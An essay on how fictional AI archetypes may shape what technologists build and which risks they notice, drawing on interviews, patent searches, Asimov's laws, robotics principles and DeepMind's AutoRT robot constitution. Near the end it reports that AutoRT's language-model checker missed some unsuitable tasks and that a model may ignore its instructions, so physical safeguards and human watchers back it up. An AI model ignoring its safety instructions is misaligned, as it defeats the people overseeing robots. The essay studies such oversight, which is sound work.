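# How fictional archetypes of AI shape what labs build and which risks they notice

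## The main archetypes and what it would take to show their influence

Fictional archetypes of artificial intelligence (AI) are recurring characters and plots that people recognise even when they do not know the original work. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* can usually still describe a machine that decides to wipe out humanity. Engineers, company founders and government officials often say that such stories influenced their work on AI. Some say a story gave them a product to build, others a danger to prevent, and others only a reason to enter the field. Historians and sociologists of technology were studying this kind of influence long before the current AI companies existed. Their work provides useful concepts and reasons to doubt several of the best-known examples.

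### Three archetypes

In the uprising archetype, machines turn on their makers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill almost everyone. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. In the companion archetype, an artificial being becomes a friend or lover. A lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), and a bereaved woman orders an artificial copy of her dead partner in "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. The servant archetype is a capable, obedient machine. Examples include the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, whose built-in laws require them to protect and obey people, and the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which answers the crew's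 spoken questions.

Some works use more than one archetype. HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship as a servant until it starts killing the crew.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) offers a more systematic scheme. It surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts their contents into four pairs, each a hope and a parallel fear. The last column below roughly matches these pairs to the three archetypes and is not part of the original scheme.

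| Hope | Parallel fear | Nearest archetype |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | None of the three |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Servant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other | Companion |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people | Uprising |

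In this scheme, whether people see the hope or the fear in a pair depends on whether they have control. A machine that does all the work, for instance, looks like ease to people who still direct it and like obsolescence to people who no longer do. The pairing is useful for studying influence because anyone who takes a product idea from a story has usually met the matching fear in the same story, so it makes sense to ask whether they took up both.

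Cave and Dihal argue that these perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when the perceptions are far from the real technology. Their catalogue of hopes and fears does not by itself show that this has happened in any given case. The follow-up, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), does not show it either. It turned the four pairs into eight claims about AI and asked members of the public to evaluate them. A survey like that can show how people respond to each hope and fear, but not whether they got it from a story.

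### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims. Fiction may set product aims, so that a company builds a certain kind of assistant because its engineers saw one on television. It may determine which risks people notice. It may also cause people to miss other risks, because attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the rest, an effect usually called crowding out. The anthropologist Beth Singler says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that AI narratives written mostly by and for young white men directly influence AI researchers and their research. She could mean any of the three claims.

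A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, an engineer might copy a gadget from a film without thinking about risk. A film might also make people worry about robot soldiers without making them worry less about biased hiring software.

A design document or an early interview could be enough to show that a story shaped a product aim. To show that a story decided which risks people noticed, one has to rule out that they were already worried and turned to the story afterwards. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other risks, recalls that every article about the group's early work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. Her account is good evidence of which image editors chose but weak evidence that the film produced the concern, since the institute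 was already campaigning and has had to work against the image ever since.

Crowding out is probably the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires comparing how much attention a neglected harm gets with the story and without it. Experiments are therefore stronger evidence than anecdotes. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) takes a strong position close to the crowding-out claim. She traces the idea of AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, to fiction, and argues that literal readings of fiction are damaging the world. Even if she is right about where the idea came from, it could still be correct, and its popularity may not have drawn attention away from other harms.

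A story can also draw attention to a real risk while leaving people confused about it. In the film *Minority Report* (2002), police arrest people for crimes that three psychics have foreseen. Real predictive policing software can send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already watched most closely. New America's *Dystopian Sci-Fi and the Fear of Today and Tomorrow's Technology* points out that people who discuss this software through the film may conclude only that it is creepy, without working out how it operates.

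### Routes from a story to a decision

In *Better Made Up*, a working paper for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Bassett, Steinmueller and Voss (2013) built a database of 280 objects from a century of science fiction and traced how some of them moved between stories and real technology. They report that fictional technologies affect how people frame work already under way far more often than they inspire engineers to build them. Researchers on stealth materials, for example, invoke Harry Potter's invisibility cloak.

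Fiction could plausibly influence AI labs in several less direct ways, such as by shaping people's choice of career. In Longreads' *How science fiction writers inform the way we think*, the astrophysicist Jordin Kare says he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) because the hero of a Robert Heinlein novel went there. But he says he chose astrophysics because the large-scale workings of the universe interested him, so the novel's influence on where he studied is clearer than its influence on what he studied. A story can also give engineers a picture of the finished product, including how it should feel to use, before anyone knows how to make the parts.

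Shared vocabulary is a third possibility, and AI has an unusual amount of it. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) collects examples from across the field's history. Asimov called the fear of humanlike machines the "Frankenstein complex". The investor Peter Thiel used "Skynet" as shorthand for the outcome in which humanity loses. In 1964 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared computers to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. He also explained a technical problem using the tale of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener argued that a machine set to pursue a goal will likewise deliver what its operators asked for and ignore whatever they forgot to mention. The story seems to have helped him explain an idea that he could have reached and defended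 without it.

Stories can also create public demand, and people can use them afterwards to justify what they built. The two are easy to confuse, because a company that compares its product to a famous film is trying to create demand by claiming that the film inspired it. In 2007, a Microsoft manager promised customers that the company's new touch-screen computer would feel like *Minority Report*. *Precog visions* (Glenhaber and Sridharan, 2025), a study of how technology journalists use the film, found more than 200 *Wired* articles between 2002 and 2020 that compared new technologies to it, including some technologies that do not appear in the film.

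### Diegetic prototypes

David Kirby, a scholar of science communication, gives the best-developed account of how a film creates demand for a technology. In *The Future Is Now*, Kirby (2010) coined the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that exists only in the world of a story (its diegesis) but works properly there. He explains in Cal Poly Magazine's *Questions and Answers* that people have to believe that a technology can work, that they need it and that it is safe. A diegetic prototype shows all three to a large audience. Unlike a real prototype, it breaks down only when the script requires it, and the characters treat it as ordinary.

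Kirby's clearest example is the film *Threshold*, which opened in September 1981 and in which a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Early in the film, another patient's donor heart fails, which establishes the need for an artificial one. The doctors assure the woman that she will be the same person afterwards, and the audience hears the device whirr and sees blood flow through it. Robert Jarvik designed the film's heart and modelled it on his own Jarvik-7. Surgeons in Utah implanted a Jarvik-7 in a living patient in December 1982.

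The engineer John Underkoffler did something similar for *Minority Report*, whose hero sorts computer data by moving his hands in the air. Underkoffler worked out a complete language of gestures, with a dictionary and training videos, although the film uses only a fraction of it. He also proposed a flaw in which the data slides into a corner of the screen when the hero reaches out to shake someone's hand. This makes the interface look sensitive and therefore real. Investors and companies approached him after the film came out. He founded Oblong Industries and won a development contract with the defence firm Raytheon.

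Both men had their designs before filming began, so neither case shows a film giving an engineer an idea. The films may have helped bring money and public acceptance, but for *Minority Report* the evidence is largely the testimony of Underkoffler, who had a company to promote. Glenhaber and Sridharan note that Underkoffler imagined a tool for office work, while the gesture interfaces that sold best were for video games. Reviewers doubted that anyone wanted to make arm gestures at a desk all day.

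Kirby distinguishes diegetic prototypes from "speculative scenarios", such as the journey to the centre of the Earth in *The Core* (2003), which film-makers make look plausible while knowing it is impossible. He also restricts the term to screen media, because a novel cannot show a device running. By that standard, the *Star Trek* computer qualifies more easily than Asimov's printed robots. Film-makers' intentions do not determine how others use their work. The makers of *Minority Report* meant its crime prediction system as a critique, but journalists still cite it when they describe real prediction software. Some scientists advise on films in order to warn audiences. In a piece for the Walker Art Center, Kirby describes disaster films as showing audiences a bleak future that they can still avoid.

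### Why coming first does not prove influence

*Star Trek* put a handheld communicator on television in 1966. On 3 April 1973, the Motorola engineer Martin Cooper made the first handheld cell phone call on a New York street (WHYY, *'Father of cell phone' reflects on making first call*). Lists of fiction's successful predictions often connect the two. *When cinema anticipates the future* (Ponzini, 2025) presents the communicator as a conceptual precursor of the cell phone. Cooper endorsed the connection in a 2005 television film about the *Star Trek* actor William Shatner.

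Cooper has since withdrawn the endorsement, calling it a mistake in Good Times' *Cell Phone Inventor Martin Cooper on How His Technology Changed the World*. Engineers had been developing cellular technology since the late 1950s, well before the programme existed. He says his actual inspiration was comic-strip detective Dick Tracy's two-way wrist radio, which The Star's *He pioneered the cellphone* (2025) dates to 1946.

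The corrected version also deserves some caution, since Cooper was recalling events from decades earlier and had already gone along with one wrong account. He also gives a commercial explanation that doesn't depend on the comic strip. He says Motorola would not have started on cellular phones if its rival AT&T had not tried to turn them into a monopoly. His colleagues had also seen airport staff carrying portable radios and concluded that people did not want a phone fixed to a car. Dick Tracy may help explain why Cooper wanted a phone that people could carry, but it does much less to explain why Motorola paid for one.

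### Four questions for each case

A convincing case for influence has to answer four questions:

1. What record ties the story to the decision? A memo or interview from the time is worth more than a recollection from after the product became famous. Patents that cite a story can help, as can interviews with engineers. Sometimes a good record weakens the claim. Popular accounts credit H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* with giving the physicist Leo Szilard the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard, as The Week's *Can science fiction spur scientific innovation?* reports, denied that the book had started him wondering whether nuclear energy was possible, and the discovery of the neutron in 1932 influenced him more directly.
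2. What did people then build or regulate? Many admirers of a film never act on it. Where they do, the result should share specific features with the story, since almost any talking machine resembles some fictional one.
3. Which harms did they list, and which did they leave out? If a law or a company's safety plan covers the danger in the plot and little else, that is suggestive. An omission counts only if the people involved could reasonably have known about the harm at the time.
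4. What rival explanation exists? Competition, cost, an earlier technical idea or an actual accident might have produced the same decision.

The last question often has no firm answer, because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the story. Bassett and colleagues discuss the communications satellite, which people commonly credit to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke described the idea in a 1945 article, about twenty years before the first commercial service, and later joked that he had advanced the technology by about fifteen minutes. The sociologist Robert Merton held that several people usually reach a discovery independently, because the idea is already "in the air". Bassett and colleagues agree, and suggest that science fiction is part of that air. Their suggestion is reasonable, but it makes any single story's contribution very hard to isolate.

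### When researchers supply the fiction

Research also influences fiction, and *2001* is a well-documented case. While preparing the film, Kubrick consulted scientists and companies in the United States and Europe. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, his advisers included I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In the mid-1960s Good described what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was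 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He added, in a passage that Musa Giuliano quotes, that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

Another adviser was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. The two surviving accounts of his advice differ somewhat. In a report from the time of the production, which the website Afflictor quotes, the writer Jeremy Bernstein says Kubrick asked whether the things he planned for his computers were likely by 2001 and was pleased to learn that they were. In a 2011 recording, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled Kubrick asking whether computers would be able to speak coherently by then. He remembered answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying. Bernstein's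 account is secondhand and Minsky gave his with the benefit of hindsight, so it is hard to know how optimistic Minsky was at the time.

Kubrick drew on the expectations of working researchers when he put HAL on screen, so a resemblance between HAL and a real system doesn't by itself show that the film influenced the engineers. They might have taken the idea from the film, or equally from Good's paper or Minsky's teaching. If they took it from Good or Minsky, the film and the machine are alike because both drew on the same research.

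## What interviews and patents show about fiction's influence on technologists

To learn how common fiction's influence is among technologists, researchers need to question many of them or search a large body of technical documents, because one inventor's story is only a single case. Only a few researchers have tried either method.

### Interviews with AI researchers

For *What AI researchers read* (2022), the literary scholar Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They describe the work as a pilot study and present their findings alongside previously published evidence. They identify six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, the formation of a research community, communication with other people about the science, ethical thinking, and the modelling of possible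 future societies.

*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction's influence. A researcher who worked on network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* influenced the team's work when it came out. The team already had its research ideas, and the novel made them think about a cooler interface. Another interviewee, who worked on affective computing, which deals with human emotion, said that Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of how people behave.

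Dillon says that claims of fiction directly influencing research are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal or less clear-cut than they seem. Her example of fiction setting a research goal directly was already on record. After Arthur C. Clarke put a space elevator in his fiction, Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying and failing to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

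Fiction had a clearer effect on some people's careers and sense of belonging. One interviewee said Asimov's robot stories were a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, a real-life counterpart to the stories' robot psychologist, Susan Calvin. A major British AI research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a signal that she ought to read them. According to Dillon, such shared reading can bring a community together but may also keep people out, particularly if most of the stories that circulate are by white Anglo-American men, as the interviews suggest they might be.

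When the researchers talked about explaining their work to the public, they brought up *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars*. Some said such stories had influenced them. The researchers also had to know the stories because their audiences did, and they sometimes used one to begin explaining why real AI is nothing like it.

Interviewees connected ethics with works further from the usual archetypes. One said Andrei Tarkovsky's films helped them think about minds in a way the philosophical literature did not. Another credited Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with cultivating an ethical self-consciousness. Researchers drew their pictures of future societies mainly from science fiction, such as Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Banks's Culture novels, but the life and literature of the Bloomsbury group also served as a model for a world without work.

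Twenty interviews are enough to show that these kinds of influence exist, but far too few to show how common they are. If ten out of twenty randomly chosen researchers said a novel had led them into the field, the true share among all researchers could still plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. A sample this small can also miss some kinds of influence entirely. If one researcher in ten would report a particular kind, there is about a 12 per cent chance that none of the twenty would mention it.

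Those figures assume a random sample, and people who agree to discuss their leisure reading may well read more than their colleagues. The interviews also had no comparison group. Chemists or civil engineers might give similar answers, in which case fiction would have no special connection with AI. Since the researchers were describing their own past, some may have given a favourite book more credit than it deserved. Dillon says the six categories need testing on other groups of people, scientific fields and media.

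Willard McCarty, who edits the journal that published the interviews, sees a different gap in *AI & SF?* (2022). He calls the question Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard pursued "biographical", and is also interested in whether AI as a field is always directed at a future it has not reached. He quotes the computer scientist Hector Levesque's definition of AI as the study of making computers behave as they do in the movies. Interviews about individual reading would not reveal whether the field has that character, because it could have it even if few of its members could name a film that changed their work.

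### Searching patents for signs of fiction

Patents offer a much larger body of evidence, which doesn't depend on anybody's memory. A patent describes an invention in enough detail for others in the field to make it, and in return the inventor gets exclusive rights for about twenty years. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the science fiction magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and held dozens of patents himself, thought stories could spread inventions in a similar way. An author could describe a device without knowing how to build it, and a professional inventor could read the story years later and make the device work. In 1952 he proposed that authors should be able to get provisional patents on their ideas.

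Two patent scholars have used patent databases to test what they call the Gernsback hypothesis, that stories influence what inventors make. For it to hold in a given case, the story must have contained something technically useful, and a later inventor must have absorbed it and been influenced by it in what they made, so a correct prediction alone is not enough. The scholars compared three kinds of evidence: a story that predates a patent, a formal citation of a story, and an informal mention in a patent's text.

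Radar is an even clearer example than the cell phone of a technology that fiction described first but apparently did not influence. In a story that Gernsback published in 1911, the hero bounces a "pulsating polarized ether wave" off a Martian's spacecraft to work out its position and speed. The British inventor Robert Watson-Watt filed his first patent in the field in 1917, and armed forces widely adopted radar in the 1930s. Watson-Watt had never known of the story and was astonished when someone eventually showed it to him. The radio pioneer Lee de Forest admired Gernsback's foresight but told him in 1944 that probably none of the researchers of the 1930s had read the story.

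The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had the idea before Gernsback, and received patents in 1905 and 1906 for a device that used reflected electrical waves to detect ships and trains. Relying on chronology can also mean missing real influence. An invention usually changes a great deal between the first idea and the patent, so a story that did inspire an engineer may look nothing like the final device.

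To get a patent, an inventor has to show that the invention is new and not obvious compared with the "prior art", meaning everything already available to the public, including fiction. When Charles Hall applied to patent a waterbed, the examiner at first rejected the application because Robert Heinlein had described a "hydraulic bed" in his novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). Hall got his patent only after adding technical details that Heinlein had left out.

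The waterbed is a good example of fiction affecting a patent, but weak evidence that fiction inspired the invention. The examiner, not Hall, raised the novel, and only needed to show that the idea was already public. Hall might never have read the book. A better-known citation from the 2010s has the same problem. When Apple sued Samsung over the design of the iPad, Samsung pointed to the flat tablets that the astronauts use in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Samsung wanted to show that the design was old, so it didn't matter to its argument whether anyone at Apple had the film in mind.

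Applicants sometimes voluntarily mention fiction in the body of a patent. The clearest case involves the word "metaverse", which Neal Stephenson coined in his novel *Snow Crash* (1992) for a shared virtual world. The word appears in patents only after the novel came out, so it can be used to trace the novel's influence. A New York University patent filed in 1997, for a system that scripts the behaviour of animated characters, cites the book. The inventors note that Stephenson touches on the importance of good tools for creating avatars but does not describe any. They present their system as extending his ideas, with characters that act on their own instead of standing in for a person.

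Here the record ties the story to a specific technical aim and also shows where the story's contribution ended. The novel described a world and a need, and the inventors had to work out the method for themselves. Few other mentions are so informative. A search of Google Patents in October 2025 found the name "Isaac Asimov" 75 times, and the reasons varied widely:

- Some applicants used his work to explain a term such as "cyborg" or to suggest that an idea was plausible.
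- One inventor renamed a database system "AC" as a tribute to the all-knowing computer in Asimov's story "The Last Question".
- A Google patent on web search used Asimov and his novel *The Robots of Dawn* as an example of an author paired with a book. Any other author would have done equally well.

A separate search for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics returned 112 results in patents on robots and AI, more than the search for his full name, probably because this search required only his surname. One of the inventors praised Asimov for anticipating the difficulties of building thinking machines, while another thought the laws too simple for today's robots. "Star Trek" returned 3,791 results. These totals are small compared with the millions of patents in the database, and they include jokes and convenient illustrations as well as serious acknowledgments of influence. Patent attorneys also write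 most of the text, so the attorney may have added a reference to *Star Trek* as a vivid comparison.

### Why patents leave influence out

Fiction could influence many inventors and still appear in few patents, because patent law gives applicants few reasons to mention it. Applicants must disclose the prior art they know of that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent, but they don't have to say what inspired them. If a technical article already describes the same idea as a story, they don't have to cite the story as well, even if it led them into engineering. They are also reluctant to volunteer a source that might get the application rejected.

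Patent examiners have their own reasons to search technical papers rather than fiction. By one estimate they spend about eighteen hours on each application, and technical papers are easier to search than novels and contain more detail. To defeat a patent by itself, a source must generally be "enabling", meaning that a skilled person could build the invention from it, and most fiction falls well short of that. Examiners can combine a story with other sources to argue that an invention is obvious, but only if the story counts as relevant to the inventor's problem, and there is no formal policy on when fiction does. The United States did not publish rejected applications until 2000, so any earlier applications that failed because of a story are mostly hidden from the public.

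Inventors' statements elsewhere can fill part of the gap. In 1900 the American engineer Simon Lake patented a submarine whose ballast tanks fill with water to dive and empty to surface, much like those of the *Nautilus* in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. In his 1938 autobiography, Lake called Verne "the director-general of my life" and said he had set out to correct the fictional vessel's faults. Evidence of this kind is rarely stronger, since Lake explicitly credited Verne and the two submarines share specific features. But the autobiography appeared long after the patent, and Robert Fulton had tested a real submarine called *Nautilus* in 1800, decades before the novel. Lake may well have owed his career to Verne, but submarines would probably have developed without either of them.

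The two patent scholars conclude that fiction matters to some inventors but probably has no influence on the vast majority. They found no evidence that stories drive technical progress on a broad scale by disclosing useful information. The conclusion that fiction matters to some inventors seems well supported. The estimate about the majority is reasonable but still a guess, because patents leave out so much.

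### *Black Mirror*, Twitter and patent filings

Another approach is to look for a change in patenting after a story reaches the public. Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Consumers' reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development*, did this with *Black Mirror*, a series whose episodes each tend to centre on an imagined technology. They collected Twitter reactions to the series and identified patents related to its technologies. They then checked whether Twitter engagement with each technology and the average number of related patents filed per day changed around the date the episode first aired.

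Twitter engagement changed significantly in most cases, but the rate of patent filing did so in only a subset of them. The proposed explanation is that a company working on an unfamiliar product doesn't know whether anyone will want it, and public reactions to a fictional version give it some free information about demand. This has little to do with engineers getting ideas from television. It is close to Kirby's account of how films create demand for a technology, except that here the companies learn from the audience.

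The result is a correlation, and it could arise in several ways without any influence. Television writers often choose technologies that are already in the news, and whatever put them there may also be leading companies to file more patents. Inventors usually work for months or years before they file, so a change soon after an episode would mostly reflect projects that began before it aired. Checking twenty technologies at the usual 5 per cent significance level should also produce about one apparent change by chance, even if television has no effect. A stronger test would compare each technology with similar ones that did not appear in the series and look for signs that the companies had followed the reactions.

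### How often technologists cite fiction, and what they say about risk

The best available figure on how often researchers refer to science fiction comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), a field next to AI. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading HCI conference, for six spellings of "science fiction". The term appeared in 83 papers, or about 1.4 per cent, but in 31 of these it was trivial, for instance because a film recommendation system listed science fiction as a genre. Only 21 of the remaining 52 named a particular work or author, which is roughly one in 280 of all the papers searched.

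Interest seemed to be growing, since 33 of the 83 papers came from the three conferences between 2015 and 2017. The search ended in January 2018, well before the current generation of AI systems. It would also have missed any paper that discussed *Minority Report* without using the words "science fiction". Like patent applicants, researchers have little reason to mention their childhood reading. The figure of 1.4 per cent therefore measures how often people in one field refer openly to the genre, and the share it has influenced could be much higher. Nobody has a comparable figure for the staff of AI companies.

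These studies provide almost no evidence about how fiction affects which risks technologists notice. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard come closest, because some of their interviewees said that fiction helped them think about ethics. To connect that with attention to risk, a researcher would have to record which harms people worry about, which they overlook, and how both vary with what they have read or watched. Patents are even less suitable, since applicants have to explain what an invention does and why it is new, but have little reason to list the harms it might cause. The *Black Mirror* study would also miss any engineer who abandoned a project because of the warnings in many episodes, since that engineer would have filed no patent.

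## Asimov's laws and the rules written for robots

Rules for robots are better evidence than patents of which risks people notice, because anyone who writes rules has to decide which harms to prevent. Since 2010, a group of British academics, the European Parliament and Google DeepMind have written such rules, and all three referred to the laws Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

### How the laws work in the stories

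Asimov first set out the Three Laws of Robotics in full in "Runaround" (1942). In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

He later added a "Zeroth Law", which extends the First Law to humanity as a whole.

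Asimov was reacting against stories in which the robot was a menace. In a foreword to Joseph Engelberger's *Robotics in Practice* (1980), he recalled imagining robots as machines engineered to do their jobs safely. But many of his plots depend on the laws producing a result that nobody wanted. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun, and Speedy does not come back. The order was given casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. The manufacturer had also strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was an expensive model, and a danger near the selenium could destroy a robot. Speedy circles the selenium pool at the distance where the two laws balance, talking nonsense. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat, which triggers the First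 Law.

### Engelberger and the first industrial robot

Joseph Engelberger, who brought the first industrial robot to market, admired Asimov. A 1982 New York Times article, excerpted in Afflictor's *Isaac Is More Than Just A Whimsical Tribute To Mr. Asimov* (2016), reports that Asimov's stories caught his imagination when he was a physics student at Columbia University. In Robotiq's *Joseph F. Engelberger*, his daughter says that the idea for the robot, the Unimate, came partly from the dreams he took from Asimov's writing.

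But the basic machine was the idea of the inventor George Devol, not Engelberger. Devol applied for the patent in 1954, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans*, and met Engelberger at a party in 1956. Devol had already built a "teachable machine" that followed magnetically recorded commands, and Tedium (2018) quotes his account of the next step: "Let's put a hand on the machine and move parts around." He called the result a programmed article-transfer device. Engelberger insisted on "robot" and told an interviewer that he wasn't going to have any fun otherwise, as The New York Review of Books recounted in 1985. The name came from fiction, which may well also have led Engelberger to become the machine's most determined salesman.

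The Unimate began work at a General Motors plant in 1961. Workers programmed it by pushing its arm into each position and pressing a button to record it. It could not sense its surroundings, so it could not have distinguished a person from a car part or obeyed the First Law. In Electronic Design's *Joseph Engelberger* (2008), Engelberger said such robots appealed to car makers because reprogramming them for the next model saved money.

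The servant archetype is easier to see in Engelberger's later plans for a household robot. In *Is your robot really friendly?*, Engelberger (1998) cited Asimov and proposed that people deal with a service robot as they would with a "subservient fellow human being". He wanted it "smart enough to do the job and dumb enough not to mind", and credited that ideal to Čapek's *R.U.R.* Čapek's robots do eventually mind, so Engelberger had adopted the play's hope without its fear. He also had a reason unrelated to fiction, having watched his ageing parents go through several live-in carers before one suited them.

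### Rules for people instead of robots

In September 2010 two British research councils held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The participants drafted five principles and published them online in 2011. The formal version, *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), describes Asimov's laws as a useful starting point that would not work in practice, because a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm and even people get confused about what an order means. Its main objection is that the laws address robots as if they were people, when only the humans who design and use robots can be the subjects of a law.

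Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains that the group intended its first three principles as corrections of Asimov:

| Subject | Asimov's law | The group's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A robot must not injure people | People should not design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security |
| Obedience | A robot must follow orders | Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including on privacy |
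| Self-protection | A robot must preserve itself | Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure |

The other two principles have no counterpart in Asimov. Makers should not use the illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build "self defence" into a robot.

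Asimov clearly influenced the form of this document, but he was not the reason for the meeting. Bryson says the funders feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that participants were told this was a severe threat to the economy. The academics raised the issues of responsibility and deception. A 2016 British Standard on the ethical design of robots incorporated the principles.

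Other roboticists had also shifted duties from robots to their makers. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* describes Murphy and Woods's alternative laws, the first of which forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the whole human–robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out a difficulty with this approach. If only humans can be responsible, every robot that takes over a human's task replaces a responsible agent with one that is not, and somebody has to work out the consequences.

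The European Parliament addressed responsibility in more detail in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, passed in February 2017 by 451 votes to 138. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem and Čapek's robot, and quotes Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth, in a footnote. Members agreed with the British group that the laws must apply to designers, producers and operators, reasoning that nobody can convert them into machine code.

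The rest of the resolution has little to do with fiction. Under the existing European directive on defective products, an injured person had to prove the defect and show that it caused the damage. Members thought this might be impossible with a robot that learns from its own experience after it leaves the factory. They asked the European Commission to propose legislation and to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. They presented electronic personhood, which sounds like science fiction, as one possible answer to the liability problem, and stated that for now responsibility must lie with a human.

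### Google DeepMind's robot constitution

The most direct use of Asimov's wording is in AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that sends robots around offices to practise handling objects and collect training data. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) ran it for seven months in four buildings, with more than 20 robots at a time at its peak. One AI model describes what a robot's camera sees, and a language model then proposes tasks, such as wiping a table. The language model also checks each task and either rejects it or decides how the robot should attempt it, which can include having a human operate the arm.

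Both the proposing and the checking steps use a written "robot constitution". The method follows Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic for chatbots, in which a model criticises its own output against a list of rules. The robot constitution begins with three "foundational rules" adapted from Asimov's laws. Safety rules then exclude tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and rules about the robot's body exclude lifting anything heavier than a book and tasks that need two arms.

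Ahn and colleagues removed the laws' ban on allowing harm through inaction, because their robots have limited agency. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to endanger the robots by asking for unsuitable tasks than the reverse. Under that ranking, Speedy would have refused to go near the selenium.

In 64 ordinary scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which 88 per cent were acceptable. The checking step raised this to 93 per cent but caught only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, and the human operators rejected the other 14. The researchers also set up scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Only 18 per cent of the tasks proposed in these scenes were acceptable with no constitution and no checking step, compared with 83 per cent when the model used the constitution both to propose tasks and to check them.

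These tests compared using the whole constitution with using none of it, so they do not show whether Asimov's part mattered. The practical rules may account for most of the effect. The prompt for the checking step includes five examples of tasks to reject, and only one of them, picking up a person, cites a rule adapted from Asimov.

Ahn and colleagues did not rely on the constitution for safety, since a language model may ignore its instructions. The robots stop moving if the force on their joints passes a threshold, and each has a physical emergency stop button. At least one person has to keep all the robots in sight unless barriers enclose the workspace. Staff also remove dangerous objects beforehand. Many of these precautions are standard in robotics and would protect people even if the constitution failed.

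### Testing models on fictional dilemmas

AutoRT's researchers wrote their constitution by hand. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tried to generate constitutions automatically from fiction. They asked Google's Gemini model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an important decision, and ended up with 824, including 95 scientific books. For each decision, Gemini described the situation, what the machine did and what else it could have done. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. Gemini worked from memory and sometimes got the story wrong. It described Skynet in *The Terminator* as attacking to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself.

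Gemini also wrote more than 13,000 rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. The researchers combined these into constitutions, in some cases by having the model add one rule at a time and discard any that overlapped with another or seemed unethical. They then had it list the ethical problems with each rule and rewrite it, up to ten times. A rule derived from *R.U.R.* at first allowed a robot to use violence in immediate self-defence. After five rewrites, it prohibited self-defence that posed any risk to a human, which is close to what the British group had decided in 2010.

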